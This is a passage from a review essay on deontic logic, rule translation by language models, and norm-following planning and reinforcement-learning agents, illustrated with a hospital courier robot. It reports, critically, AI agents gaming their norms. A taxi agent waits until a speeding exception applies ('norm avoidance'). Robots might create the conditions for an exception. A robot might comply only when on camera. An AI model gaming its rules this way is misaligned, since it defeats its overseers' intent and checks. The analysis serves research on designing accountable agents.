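R may also be unsure whether a duty applies. Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026), in *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, let the condition of a norm refer to what an agent believes ("doxastic" means "concerning belief"). In their main example, an emergency vehicle approaches a self-driving car from behind. The car should move right to let it pass, but there may be a cyclist on that side. These two norms have different effects:

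- Do not move right if you believe a cyclist is there.
- Do not move right if you cannot rule out that a cyclist is there.

If the car has no information about cyclists, only the second norm forbids it to move. R's hospital could make a similar choice for calls that are hard to hear. It could require R to respond either if R believes the call is urgent or if R cannot rule out that it is.

Engesser and Ciabattoni make factual detachment an axiom. They have no axiom for deontic detachment, but a norm's condition may itself be an obligation, so the programmer can get the same result by writing "R ought to collect the dose if it ought to deliver it". Obligations apply only to simple contents, never to combinations with "and" or "or", which blocks Alf Ross's paradox about mailing or burning the letter. Something can also be both obligatory and forbidden without contradiction.

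In this logic, R therefore still has both duties at 21:50. Each norm has a weight, and R chooses the option whose violations have the smallest total weight. Suppose the duty to deliver the urgent item has a weight of 2 and the duty to deliver the dose has a weight of 1. A third norm, also with a weight of 1, requires R to tell Ana if it does not deliver the dose on time. A separate constraint excludes making both deliveries.

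| R's decision | Norms violated | Total weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deliver the urgent item and tell Ana | Dose | 1 |
| Deliver the urgent item and say nothing | Dose, message | 2 |
| Deliver the dose | Urgent item | 2 |
| Deliver neither and tell Ana | Dose, urgent item | 3 |

R should deliver the urgent item and tell Ana. R needs no special rule for overridden promises, because the duty to deliver the dose is still in force and R knows it will violate that duty. Engesser and Ciabattoni point out that breaking both a duty and its follow-up duty always counts as worse than breaking the first alone, whatever positive weights the programmer chooses.

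The method also avoids making R report a missed dose too early, which unrestricted factual detachment can require, because R works out the consequences of each decision separately. The duty to report a late dose counts only against decisions that make the dose late, and R can still choose to deliver it.

Weights have to be chosen with care because they add up. If R had promised three doses to patients in the same room, each with a weight of 1, they would outweigh the urgent item. With priorities in defeasible deontic logic, by contrast, a stronger rule beats any number of weaker ones. Adding weights seems right for three equally serious needs, but it would be wrong if it let many trivial errands outweigh an emergency.

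When the agent's beliefs don't settle a relevant fact, it assumes the worst case for each option. Suppose that failing to make way for the emergency vehicle has a weight of 1, and moving right when a cyclist is there has a weight of 2. The car does not know whether there is a cyclist, so it stays where it is, even though moving would be better if the lane were empty.

Engesser and Ciabattoni prove that the best decision given the agent's beliefs is also the best given the facts if two requirements are met. The norms' conditions must refer to the agent's own beliefs, whose contents the agent has settled, and those beliefs must be true. For example, if the norm forbids a car from moving right whenever it cannot rule out a cyclist, staying put is the best decision for an uncertain car, given either its beliefs or the facts. But a car that wrongly rules out a cyclist does not violate this norm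 when it moves into her path, although the norm was supposed to protect her. Engesser and Ciabattoni have not yet implemented their method or tested how well it scales.

### Where the ranking comes from

All these solutions need somebody to decide that the urgent item matters more than the dose. Governatori and colleagues place no restriction on how a programmer ranks two rules. Sometimes the law supplies the ranking, as in their example of an Australian statute that forbids people to engage in credit activities but exempts licence holders.

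A common principle is that the more specific rule wins. *An Update Semantics for Defeasible Obligations* (van der Torre, 2013) uses this principle to distinguish violations from exceptions. An unmet obligation counts as violated unless a more specific obligation overrides it. The aim is to give criminals as few opportunities as possible to claim that their behaviour was exceptional.

R can't resolve the conflict by preferring the more specific duty, because neither a promised dose nor an urgent call is a special case of the other. Ranking every duty of R's post above every promise would also work badly, because tidying a shelf would then take priority over delivering a promised antidote. The hospital could rank urgent deliveries above routine ones, but Mr Bell may have to take his dose on time, and the doctor may have called an item urgent out of habit.

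The Scottish philosopher W. D. Ross thought that no general ranking of duties could settle conflicts between them. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), he described *prima facie* duties, such as keeping promises, making up for past wrongs and helping others. Each would determine what a person ought to do if no other duty were involved. When they conflict, she has to judge which is more pressing in the particular situation. Ross accepted that some kinds of duty are usually weightier than others, but he denied that they could be put in a fixed order, and he thought that even a careful judgement might be wrong.

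A defender of written rankings could answer that the programmer can add the relevant facts to the rules. "Urgent calls outrank routine doses" and "time-critical doses outrank urgent calls for supplies" are easy to write. Horty goes further and lets the priorities be conclusions of default rules, so R could reason about which duty is stronger before it decides what to do. Governatori and colleagues describe something similar for exceptions to the Italian constitution's guarantee of equality. A decision-maker weighs two possible exceptions against the facts of a case and then writes a rule that ranks them.

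This reply is convincing for situations the hospital has foreseen. Written priorities also let staff know in advance what R will do, which is difficult if the answer depends on judgement at the time. Ross's point still applies to situations the hospital has not foreseen. Someone has to judge which facts matter before writing the rule, and if a new case involves a fact nobody considered, R could apply the rule correctly and still make the wrong delivery.

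R therefore needs to recognise when the ranking is incomplete, and a sceptical logic has an advantage here. In Waldner and colleagues' example, one rule forbids the cube to enter the central cell and another requires it to enter when the sign is red, with no priority between them. Entering and staying out are then both permitted, and a further rule requires the robot to stop moving when this happens. Stopping would not suit R, which must leave by 21:51 to deliver the urgent item on time, but a similar rule could make R call the nurse in charge immediately.

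### What an overridden promise leaves

Ross also thought that a promise still matters when someone is right to break it. Suppose a person misses an appointment because she stopped to help someone in distress. She has no reason to feel guilty, but she should feel some regret, and she ought to make it up somehow to the person she was going to meet.

van der Torre and Tan (1995), in *Cancelling and overshadowing*, distinguish two ways in which an obligation can lose its force. Another obligation may *cancel* it, or a violation may *overshadow* it. In *DefDiode*, Tan and van der Torre (1995) represent the difference with two separate rankings, one for how ideal a situation is and one for how normal it is. R's failure to deliver through carelessness makes the situation less ideal, while an urgent call makes it less normal.

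The distinction prevents R from treating every exception as a violation, but Ross's view does not fit neatly into either category. If the urgent call simply cancels the promise, Ana has no claim to an explanation. If R has violated its promise, it seems to have wronged her by doing what it should have done. The systems applied to R's conflict treat the promise differently:

| System | The promise after R takes the urgent item | Does R have to tell Ana? |
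| --- | --- | --- |
| Governatori and colleagues | R has no duty to deliver the dose on time | Only if the programmer adds the message rule |
| Horty | It is still a reason, but a stronger one defeats it | Only if another default requires it |
| Piazza and Sabatini | An exception prevents the dose rule from applying | Only if another norm requires it |
| Engesser and Ciabattoni | R still has the duty and violates it | Yes, under the norm for late doses |

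Horty's version is closest to Ross's, because the promise still counts as a reason. Engesser and Ciabattoni's is the most convenient for getting Ana her message, but its records would look the same whether a robot had answered an emergency or forgotten the dose, so the program would also have to store why R made each decision.

Another problem arises if R gives up the dose for the urgent item and then delivers neither. In defeasible deontic logic, the doctor's call is enough to remove the duty to deliver the dose on time, even if R never acts on the call. By this logic, R has failed the doctor but not Ana. Under the better rule in *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* (2026), an obligation escapes violation only if a more specific one overrides it *and* the agent complies with that one. The hospital could adopt the same condition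 for priorities based on urgency, so that R has an excuse for the late dose only if it delivers the urgent item.

Mr Bell still needs his medicine. If the programmer made late delivery another link in the dose rule's chain, R would lose that duty too when the urgent call overrode the dose rule. She should therefore write a separate rule, like the message rule, that requires R to bring the dose as soon as it can. R then tells Ana about the delay, delivers the urgent item and goes straight back for Mr Bell's dose.

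## How are written duties turned into the decisions of a working agent?

So far a programmer has read the hospital's policies and written R's rules by hand, and the facts have always been correct. A working robot has to get its rules from real documents and its facts from sensors. It also has to turn its obligations into intentions and plans. Researchers have tested parts of this process, mostly in simulation, and have found errors at each step.

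### From policy text to rules

Translating rules by hand is slow. Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, report that an experienced coder can encode only four or five pages of law a day. At that rate, encoding 100 pages of hospital policy would take about a month, plus more time whenever the policy changed. Several teams have therefore tried using language models instead.

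Kaewsawee, Silpasuwanchai and Anutariya (2026), in *PolicyKG*, built a system that translates an institution's policies into constraints on its database. It works in four steps:

1. A program splits the policy documents into sentences.
2. A language model labels each sentence as an obligation, a permission, a prohibition or not a rule.
3. The model writes a formula for each rule. "Students must register before classes begin" becomes ∀x (Student(x) → O(x registers before classes begin)).
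4. A fixed program turns the formula into a constraint. For this obligation, every student's record must contain at least one such registration.

They tested the system on five policy documents from the Asian Institute of Technology in Thailand. The documents have 81 pages and 1,663 sentences, in which the system found 443 rules. The system used Mistral 7B, a language model small enough to run on an ordinary graphics card.

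The model labeled 86.9% of the rules correctly, including 290 of 308 obligations but only 46 of 60 prohibitions and 49 of 75 permissions. It labeled 22 permissions as obligations, which Kaewsawee and colleagues attribute to the word "may", since it can express either permission or possibility. A robot with this error might treat taking the lift as required when the policy only permits it.

The model wrote a usable formula for 351 rules (79.2%). Most of the other 92 were long sentences, lists or several rules joined together, and the system translated these directly into constraints. This produced 42 invalid constraints. The project's demonstration program for compliance officers skips them when it loads the rules. If R's software skipped the trolley rule, R would have no duty to lock the trolley.

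Kaewsawee and colleagues also tested the constraints for the 69 rules that had test records. Precision, the share of detections that were correct, was 97.7%, but recall, the share of relevant cases detected, was only 77.8%. The test was not independent, because the same project produced both the constraints and the reference answers.

### An audit of what the formulas can express

The project also examined whether first-order logic is expressive enough for real policies. First-order logic can express general statements about individuals, such as all students or all trolleys, but a policy that needed general statements about properties or rules would require a more complicated logic.

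For the audit, a program searched all 443 rules for six patterns that suggest a rule needs more than first-order logic. The first author then read the 92 rules that had no usable formula, in case any of them needed a stronger logic. Neither check found a rule that did. If the 443 rules were a random sample and the audit missed nothing, one could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.67% of such rules need a stronger logic.

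Both assumptions are doubtful, because all the rules came from one university and a member of the team did the reading. Kaewsawee and colleagues accept that the audit is not a proof. It also gives little evidence about whether a program will draw the right conclusions from the formulas. They adopt the axioms of standard deontic logic, which can express each part of R's missed-dose rules but derives a contradiction from them. Their system records 12 cases in which one rule overrides another but leaves reasoning about them to other software.

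### Translating into defeasible rules

Horner and colleagues had language models translate the customer-complaints part of an Australian telecommunications code directly into defeasible deontic logic, in which stronger rules and exceptions can block a conclusion. They divided the text into 22 short passages and compared the models' rules with 52 rules that experts had written.

One of the best results came from GPT-4o after extra training on 44 other passages from the code. It produced 45 rules, 36 of which fully matched an expert's rule, giving a precision of 80% and a recall of 69%. An earlier system with hand-written grammar rules had scored 59% and 67%, but its developers counted the experts' rules differently, so the figures are not directly comparable.

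In this comparison the models always labelled obligations, permissions and prohibitions correctly. Their mistakes were mainly in the conditions of rules and in the connections between them:

| Error | In the complaints code | A similar error on the ward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing general rule | The model lists when a supplier may close a complaint but omits the rule against closing it otherwise | R may leave the trolley unlocked when a nurse is there, but has no duty to lock it at other times |
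| Unnecessary conditions | The prohibition on closing a complaint applies only if every exception is known to be absent | R has to lock the trolley only if it can rule out every exception |
| "And" in place of "or" | Two alternative conditions must both hold | R must answer a call only if it comes from a doctor *and* a nurse |
| Invented conditions | Telling the customer about a resolution makes it permissible to close the complaint | Telling Ana about a delay makes it permissible to skip the delivery |
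| Broken cross-references | The model invents a name for "clause (c) complied with" and does not use it when it translates clause (c) | The rule for late doses refers to a delivery that no other rule mentions |

Unnecessary conditions are easy to overlook because the rule still looks right. But in defeasible deontic logic, a rule applies only when the facts in its condition are given. If a rule unnecessarily requires that no exception holds, and R has no information about whether one does, the rule does not apply and R loses the duty.

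Giving the model a list of the names it had already used did not fix the cross-references. The model reused more names but often put them in irrelevant places. Kaewsawee and colleagues got better results with a fixed vocabulary, which they tested on 15 rules from the European Union's data protection law. Their system's names matched the official ones in 1 case without the vocabulary and in 11 with it. Showing the model just the ten most similar names from the vocabulary gave 9 matches, which is not a statistically significant difference from 11.

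*Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) prompts a model to translate traffic rules into logic. Before writing any logic, the model identifies who is doing what and under which conditions, then describes the scene in ordinary language. The description could help when a rule depends on something unstated, such as the meaning of a line on the road. It could also introduce conditions that the legislator never intended, so someone should compare it with the original rule.

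The models that Horner and colleagues tested date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes, but they will not remove disagreement about what a text means. In an experiment that Horner and colleagues describe, three experienced coders translated the same provisions of the Australian Copyright Act, and only 26% to 53% of their rules matched in meaning, even after they had agreed on a common list of terms. Some of the models' apparent errors may therefore be reasonable readings that the expert did not choose. Whether a model or an expert writes the formulas, the hospital has to decide which reading R will follow.

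### How a BDI agent chooses what to do

R needs more than a correct list of obligations to act. In a BDI agent, which has explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, something must turn an obligation into an intention. *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions* (Georgeff, 2013) describes how such an agent forms new intentions from existing ones. The agent lists the ways of achieving what it already intends, compares them and commits to the best one, which becomes a new intention. Considering only options that serve its existing intentions limits the search, which matters when the agent has limited time and computing power.

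For R, the process might go like this:

1. R accepts Ana's request and derives an obligation to deliver the dose by 22:00.
2. The program adds the delivery to R's possible goals, and R forms an intention to make it.
3. R finds two ways to reach the ward, the lift and the ramp.
4. R believes that the lift is faster and forms an intention to take it.
5. If R learns that the lift is broken, it drops the intention to take the lift but keeps the intention to deliver the dose.

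In the second step, the duty affects what R does, and researchers have designed this step in different ways. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) reviews several earlier designs. Meneguzzi and Luck's agents remove plans that would violate a new prohibition and create plans to fulfil a new obligation. Kollingbaum and Norman's agents keep forbidden plans but label them as forbidden, and use one only when they cannot comply with every norm. Kollingbaum and Norman's design is better for R at 21:50. If both deliveries are obligatory, every plan violates a duty, so removing all such plans would leave R with no plan to follow.

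### Responsibilities with priorities

In *Towards Forward Responsibility in BDI Agents*, Cardoso, Ferrando and colleagues (2023) add responsibilities to this process. Each responsibility has a priority level, which the agent uses to choose between intentions. If urgent deliveries had a higher level than routine ones, R would work on the urgent item first at 21:50.

Choosing what to work on first is different from deciding which duty overrides the other. In defeasible deontic logic, the stronger rule can remove R's duty to deliver the dose on time. A priority level can simply put the dose second in R's queue, so R could still owe Ana the delivery and return to it afterwards.

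Cardoso and colleagues also let several agents share a responsibility. Each agent raises the responsibility's priority when too few agents are engaged with it and lowers it when too many are, which can affect whether the agent commits to it. Suppose R and R2 share responsibility for restocking the ward. If R2 leaves to charge, nobody is restocking, so R gives the work a higher priority. When R2 comes back and there are more robots than the job needs, R can turn to something else.

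This seems a good way to divide a role's work, because it does not matter which robot does the restocking. It would be less suitable for R's promise to Ana. R should not drop the delivery just because other robots are making deliveries, unless one of them has taken over Mr Bell's dose. Two robots might also react to the same shortage at once and both abandon what they were doing. A designer could prevent this by having them respond one at a time.

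The Computational Agent Responsibility project also produced a model in which a responsibility can contain tasks to complete, properties to maintain and smaller responsibilities to fulfil. R's responsibility as medicine courier could contain the task of delivering Mr Bell's dose, the property that an unattended trolley is locked, and a smaller responsibility for urgent requests. The tasks and properties resemble achievement and maintenance obligations. Grouping these parts would let the hospital hand the whole post to R2 at 07:00, or move only the urgent requests to another robot.

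Both models are early work. They show how an agent could use responsibilities in making decisions, but not that a hospital robot would make better decisions this way than with an ordinary list of prioritised goals.

### Planning to avoid responsibility

A planner compares sequences of actions before the agent acts. *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning* adds a further test, whether a plan could make the agent responsible for a bad outcome. It defines three ways of being responsible for something that has happened:

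- An agent is *actively* responsible if its own actions guaranteed the outcome, whatever the others did, and the outcome was not inevitable.
- An agent is *passively* responsible if it could have prevented the outcome by acting differently while everyone else acted as they did.
- An agent is *contributively* responsible if it belonged to a group whose actions guaranteed the outcome, and the rest of the group's actions would not have guaranteed it.

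The third definition covers cases where more agents take part than the outcome requires. If three men push a car off a cliff and two would have been enough, none of them guaranteed the result and none could have prevented it alone. Each still contributed, because he and one other man were enough to push it over.

An agent *anticipates* responsibility in a plan if the plan would make it responsible in at least one possible starting situation, for at least one way the others might act. In the main example, a self-driving car at a junction does not know whether a second car has already crossed. Each car can move or wait at each of two steps, and they collide if both try to cross at the same time.

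If the first car moves immediately, the other may do the same, and the first would then be passively responsible for the collision. Waiting one step and then moving is also risky, because the other car may wait too. The only safe plan is never to move, but then the car is actively responsible for failing to cross. Even this small example requires comparing plans by their anticipated responsibility for several outcomes, which the paper leaves to future work.

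The method works better when agents share one goal. The paper proves that if every agent chooses a plan in which it anticipates no passive responsibility for missing the goal, the agents will reach it if it can be reached, even if they cannot communicate. For example, suppose two fire doors must be shut. R is beside the north door, Sam is beside the south door, and each has time to shut only the nearest one. If R shuts its door, it cannot be passively responsible for a failure, because it could not have made up for Sam's inaction. The same is true of Sam. So if both avoid passive responsibility, both doors are shut.

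This result does not help on the night when R and Sam must inspect different corridors without knowing each other's choice. If R goes north, Sam may go north too, and R could then have prevented the failure by going south. The same problem arises if R goes south. Every plan carries a risk of passive responsibility, so neither of them can choose a plan that meets the theorem's condition.

Passive responsibility depends on whether an agent could have prevented an outcome, so it does not show whose job it was to do so. A programmer could correct for this by having each agent check only the outcomes that its agreements and roles require it to prevent.

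The check can also take a lot of computation. Deciding whether a plan carries a risk of passive responsibility is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The paper outlines how existing planning programs could do the check but reports no experiments.

### Putting robot laws into a planner

Waldner and colleagues ran experiments with their simulated robot arm, which pushes a cube across a grid with a forbidden central cell. In each of the eight tasks, the cube had to reach the cell opposite its starting point. Each agent attempted 50 variations of each task, for a total of 400 runs.

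The arm receives images of the grid from a camera. Before each push, a planner builds a tree of possible push sequences. A *world model*, a program trained to predict the effects of actions, estimates what each push would do. Small programs called probes read the cube's position from that prediction. The legal rules then determine whether the position is allowed.

Three agents used the same planner but treated the legal conclusions differently. The "realistic" agent ignored them, the "social" agent discarded every push that it predicted would break the law, and the "deviant" agent added a cost for each predicted violation. The results for the rule about the central cell were:

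| Agent | Reached the goal | No violation, judging by the cube's centre | No violation, judging by the whole cube |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Realistic | 99.8% | 13.8% | 11.3% |
| Social | 66.2% | 94.8% | 65.5% |
| Deviant | 95.8% | 55.7% | 44.8% |

The rules clearly changed behaviour, as the social agent obeyed them far more often than the realistic one did. But the social agent completed only two thirds of its tasks, partly because breaking the law turned a sign red, after which the agent had to stop moving.

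The last two columns describe the same runs and differ only in whether "in the central cell" refers to the cube's centre or to any part of it. This choice changes the social agent's score by about 29 percentage points. R's trolley rule requires a similar choice, because an engineer has to decide how far away a nurse can be before the trolley counts as unattended. R's record of compliance will depend on that distance.

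Perception caused many of the violations. Waldner and colleagues tested an agent with the same rules that received the cube's true position from the simulator. It obeyed the law in 93% of runs, compared with 64.7% for the social agent under the full set of rules. The predicted position was off by 3.1 cm on average, in cells about 13 cm wide, but the worst 1% of errors were larger than a whole cell. Adding a 4 cm safety margin around the cube raised the social agent's compliance to 88.7% and helped it reach the goal more often.

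Wrong facts also led the social agent to derive duties that did not apply. A cube in the central cell has to leave it, and the agent derived this duty 129 times. In 68 of those cases, the cube was not in the cell. R would make a similar mistake if a faulty clock led it to tell Ana that a dose was late when it had arrived on time.

In a second experiment, the researchers added a rule during each run that required the cube to return to its starting cell. They also changed the sign, which withdrew any permission to enter the centre. At that moment the cube was in the central cell in 152 of the 400 runs, with permission in 112 of them. The change put the cube in violation before it could respond, just as taking over an unlocked trolley at 07:00 would put R2 in violation. In 114 of the 152 runs, the cube followed the duty to leave and was out by the next step.

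Legal reasoning took 16.6 milliseconds per decision, while planning took 12.5 seconds per push. Speed is therefore unlikely to be an obstacle to using these rules, at least when there are so few of them. The harder problems are getting accurate facts and specifying what each rule means in physical terms.

### Learning to comply by trial and error

The simplest way to teach a duty to a reinforcement-learning agent, which learns from rewards, is to subtract points for each violation. But the agent then learns to violate the duty whenever the reward for doing so exceeds the penalty.

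Alcaraz builds on a design by Neufeld that avoids this by scoring every action separately on its expected reward and its expected number of violations. The agent first finds the actions with the fewest expected violations, then chooses the one with the highest expected reward. Alcaraz's example is a self-driving taxi that has seen a customer by the road. Stopping on the road is forbidden because there is a parking space nearby, and the speed limit is 50 km/h.

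| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

The taxi drives on at 50 km/h, although both illegal actions would earn more.

Alcaraz adds advisers to this design. Each adviser is a program that represents someone with an interest in the taxi's behaviour, such as the taxi company or the police. During training, the advisers argue about whether a norm applies. The company's adviser might argue that taxis may stop on the road to pick up passengers, and the police adviser might reply that there is a parking space nearby. If the norm still applies after the arguments and the taxi has broken it, the taxi's violation score changes.

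He tested the design on a grid of 100 squares, where the taxi had to collect a passenger and drive to a building without using the pavement, speeding or stopping on the road. After two million training steps, which took about ten minutes on an ordinary processor, the taxi scored 77 of the 79 points possible without a violation. In another version of the task, it reached the maximum of 140.5, also without violations.

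The experiments compared only two variants of Alcaraz's own taxi agent. The first always minimised violations, while the second tolerated one violation. Only the tolerant taxi took a short cut across the pavement when one was available. The experiments did not include another team's design or a taxi trained without norms, so the results do not show how much the advisers improve on simpler methods.

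One advantage of learning over checking each action separately is that the agent can avoid an action that is harmless now but will make a later violation unavoidable, because the violation score includes expected *future* violations. Suppose R is considering a long optional errand at 21:40. Starting it breaks no rule, but R would not be back in time to deliver Mr Bell's dose by 22:00. A filter that looked only at the next action would allow the errand, whereas an agent that had learned from similar evenings could turn it down.

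In one version of the task, the taxi also learned to wait until evening before collecting its passenger so that it could speed legally, which its designer had not wanted. Waiting carried no penalty until the taxi had a passenger, and the rules allowed speeding in some circumstances when a passenger was late, which could happen only in the evening. Alcaraz calls this *norm avoidance*. It resembles the case in which R escapes a duty to deliver the dose by waiting until delivery is impossible, except that the taxi waits until an exception applies.

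The taxi broke no rule, so counting violations would not reveal the problem. If a hospital let robots use the emergency lift for late medicines, the robots might set off late to gain access to it. The hospital could add a rule that an exception does not apply if the robot deliberately created the conditions for it, but the program would then have to record why the robot was late. Alcaraz proposes several ways to limit norm avoidance and tests them on small artificial decision problems.

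### Learning duties from examples

In these experiments, people wrote the norms before training began. A system can instead learn duties from examples. The ETHICS dataset (2020) was an early test of whether language models could do this, and it included duties that arise from requests and roles.

Later results suggest that success on one set of examples may not carry over to another. Kaewsawee and colleagues trained a simple statistical classifier on labelled sentences from their university policies. It identified the type of rule correctly 90.3% of the time, compared with 86.9% for the language model. They then tested both on 200 lease clauses, using a score from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to each type of rule. The language model's score fell from .810 on the policies to .370 on the leases, and the classifier's fell from .863 to .360.

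The language model failed almost completely on permissions in leases, because leases often express them with phrases such as "Tenant shall be entitled to" and the model treated "shall" as a sign of an obligation. Kaewsawee and colleagues suggest that a new vocabulary for leases would solve this. As they describe their system, though, the vocabulary affects only the names in the final constraints, after the model has already chosen the wrong label, so they would also need to change the labelling step.

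They conclude that the classifier had learned the university's vocabulary rather than a general understanding of duties. That may be right, but the lease test is weak evidence for it, because they retrained the classifier on lease clauses for that test. Its low score may only show that 200 clauses were too few to learn from.

Systems can also infer obligations from what people do. Alcaraz discusses one such method, by Scheutz and Little, and raises three objections. The method needs an environment described in symbols that people understand, or they will make little sense of the norms it infers. It also assumes that nobody in the data is breaking the rules, and it cannot distinguish what people do because of a norm from what they do for convenience. A robot that watched nurses take the lift every night might conclude that it ought to take the lift. If the nurses often left the trolley unlocked,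 the robot might also conclude that there was no duty to lock it.

Alcaraz's own algorithm avoids part of this problem by starting with a known norm and learning only its exceptions. It presents these exceptions as a graph of arguments that a person can inspect. If the ward's records showed that staff left the trolley open during emergencies, the algorithm could propose an exception for emergencies, and the hospital could reject it if the staff had been careless.

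Examples are better for identifying R's role duties than its promises. Examples from many nights on the ward may show what couriers generally have to do, but not that R agreed at 21:00 to bring Mr Bell's dose by 22:00.

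## What does a set of obligations leave out of prospective responsibility?

Suppose R has a correct list of its obligations and the relevant facts, and does whatever the list requires. Several philosophers describe prospective responsibility in ways that suggest R could still fall short of it.

### Freedom over the means

The political philosopher Robert Goodin distinguishes duties from responsibilities by their content. In *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy* (1995), he gives both the form "A ought to see to it that X". For a duty, X is a specific action by A, such as feeding the dog. For a responsibility, X is a result, such as the dog's being fed, and it does not matter whether A feeds the dog, somebody else does, or the dog finds food in the neighbours' rubbish.

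The stit formula O[R stit: *d*] requires R to bring about the result *d* without specifying how. A list of obligations can therefore leave an agent to work out what to do, as someone in charge of a ward must.

However, the formula does not protect R's choice of route. The hospital could add a rule for every turn on the way to the ward, and O[R stit: *d*] would still be true even though R had nothing left to decide. Hohfeld's positions can protect this choice by giving R a privilege to choose its route and an immunity against losing that privilege.

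Stit logic is also too strict about seeing to something, because it requires R's choice to guarantee the result whatever else happens. In *Responsibility beyond Control*, van de Poel and Sand (2023) argue that a responsible agent only needs to be able to ensure the result under normal circumstances. In their example, the director of a bus company is responsible for the safety of its passengers and has to see that the company hires qualified drivers and maintains its vehicles. If she does this and a storm still causes an accident, she has fully met her responsibility.

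A programmer can write this standard as O[R stit: *n* → *d*], where *n* means "nothing abnormal happens on the way". R meets the obligation by choosing a plan that gets the dose there on time in every normal history, even if a ceiling then collapses in front of R. But the conditional is also true whenever *n* is false, so R could meet the obligation by blocking the corridor itself. The programmer has to define *n* so that only events outside R's control can make it false.

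Goodin also points out that an agent can discharge a responsibility to a greater or lesser extent, whereas it either performs a duty or does not. Some responsibilities aim at an ideal that nobody can fully reach, such as a ward where no patient ever waits for medicine. If R had a plain obligation to achieve this ideal, it would fail every night, and one late dose would be as much a failure as twenty.

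The ranking of worlds that logicians use for conditional obligations can express these degrees, with worlds that have fewer late doses ranked higher. The hospital still has to decide how many late doses are acceptable. Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, suggest judging performance against such a threshold instead of against the best possible result. If a taxi driver estimates 20 to 30 minutes to the airport and takes 25, the passenger has no reasonable complaint, even if the trip could have been done in 20.

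With these additions, a logic of obligation can represent discretion fairly well.

### Keeping watch

Goodin thinks that an agent who sees to a result must make sure that some process is under way that will produce it, check from time to time that the process is still working, and change or replace it if necessary. On this view, someone who never checks is irresponsible even if everything goes well by luck. To see to Mr Bell's dose, R might confirm at 21:00 that the pharmacy has the medicine, check at 21:30 that it is ready, and find another route if the lift breaks.

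R's existing rules require none of this. The trolley rule even gives R a reason not to look, because R derives the duty to lock the trolley only if it knows the trolley is unattended. A robot that ignored its surroundings would derive very few duties.

The obvious remedy is to add obligations to monitor. Let M(*p*) mean "R monitors whether *p* is on track". The programmer could write:

*If O[R stit: p], then O[R stit: M(p)].*

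This rule also applies to its own conclusion. If R ought to monitor the delivery, it ought to monitor its monitoring of the delivery, and so on without end. Goodin's account is open to this regress because he holds that monitoring is itself a responsibility. Replacing the duty to monitor with a duty to perform a specific action, such as photographing the trolley every five minutes, would not stop the regress on his view, since people also have to see to it that they perform their duties.

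But an endless series of obligations is harmless if one finite activity can meet all of them. Every five minutes, R could run a single routine that checks all its obligations, including the obligation to run the routine. If R missed the 21:15 check, it would discover this at 21:20.

The routine cannot detect that it has stopped altogether, so the hospital might add a separate timer that alerts a nurse. The timer could fail too, and the hospital has to stop adding safeguards at some point. Van de Poel and Sand's standard suggests where to stop, because R needs only enough supervision to secure the result in normal circumstances.

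Unforeseen dangers are a harder problem. Cranefield and Oren imagine drones mapping an area after an earthquake. The weather turns much colder, and one drone's battery drains so fast that the drone crashes. It had checked its battery before take-off, but the check did not account for temperature, probably because the drone came from a warm country.

A programmer can write a simple formula that obliges the drone to look for anything else that might go wrong. But to comply, the drone would need to know that cold drains batteries, or at least to suspect that its usual check might not work in unusual weather. Monitoring duties can make an agent check for known dangers, but they cannot give it the knowledge and imagination to notice new ones.

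### What counts as reasonable care?

The rules of R's post might require it to handle medicines with reasonable care. This is easy to write as an obligation, but R cannot act on it without knowing what reasonable care involves. The word "unattended" raised a similar problem, which an engineer could solve by choosing a distance. No single measurement can settle what counts as reasonable care, which depends on how serious the risk is and how burdensome the precautions are.

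A programmer can add count-as rules for familiar cases. Carrying glass vials upright at walking speed might count as reasonable care, except on a wet floor. The hospital can add a rule whenever a new case comes up.

Cranefield and Oren ask whether a set of norms is enough to represent best practice, or whether it also needs justifications and evidence. In their example, a city council maintains its storm drains to cope with a 1-in-20-year storm but not a 1-in-100-year storm. After a severe flood, the council can defend its decision more easily if this standard is best practice elsewhere. If practice elsewhere improves, the same drains may become hard to defend, even though the council's own rules have not changed.

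An agent can also follow its rules without taking enough care. In the earthquake scenario, a robot delivering urgent supplies meets an obstacle that is not on its map. Its rules allowed it to request a special mapping flight beforehand only if the map was at least a day old, and the map was two hours old. The delay significantly worsens the condition of wounded people. The robot complied with its rules, but a careful person might have suspected that even a two-hour-old map was unreliable after an earthquake. The human operator then lowers the minimum map age for requesting a flight to one hour.

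A defender of deontic logic could rightly reply that no logic determines which things a word applies to, just as arithmetic does not determine how many doses are on a shelf. But deciding what care is reasonable means weighing reasons for and against an action, which R was supposed to do using its rules. An obligation to take reasonable care therefore leaves much of the practical question open. The logic can help R apply the hospital's past decisions consistently, but somebody has to make a new decision when those don't cover the case.

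### Being a responsible person

People also use "responsible" as praise. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an irresponsible person has prospective responsibilities but fails to take them seriously. Two nurses can therefore have the same obligations even though only one is a responsible person. Adding an obligation to be responsible would not help, because the irresponsible nurse would not take that obligation seriously either.

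Describing what an agent would do in many situations is one way to represent the difference. An engineer could test whether R's program meets its obligations in every history of a model, or in at least 99% of the normal ones. The result would be a fact about R's dispositions, not another obligation. It would distinguish R from a robot that locks the trolley only when it is on camera, even if both had perfect records on a closely supervised ward.

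In *A Social Practice Account of Responsible Persons*, Calhoun (2024) thinks that social life depends on this kind of disposition. People normally take for granted that others will follow the basic norms of a shared activity. Surveillance and punishment can keep an activity going without this trust, but with serious drawbacks. Calhoun does not consider this basic reliability a virtue, because people expect it of nearly everyone.

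The virtue of responsibility requires more than reliability. Cowley describes a responsible person as someone who reliably considers the future with more care, imagination and sensitivity than the average person. The encyclopedia adds that such a person shows initiative and deals with problems when things go wrong. Others seldom need to hold her responsible, because she holds herself responsible.

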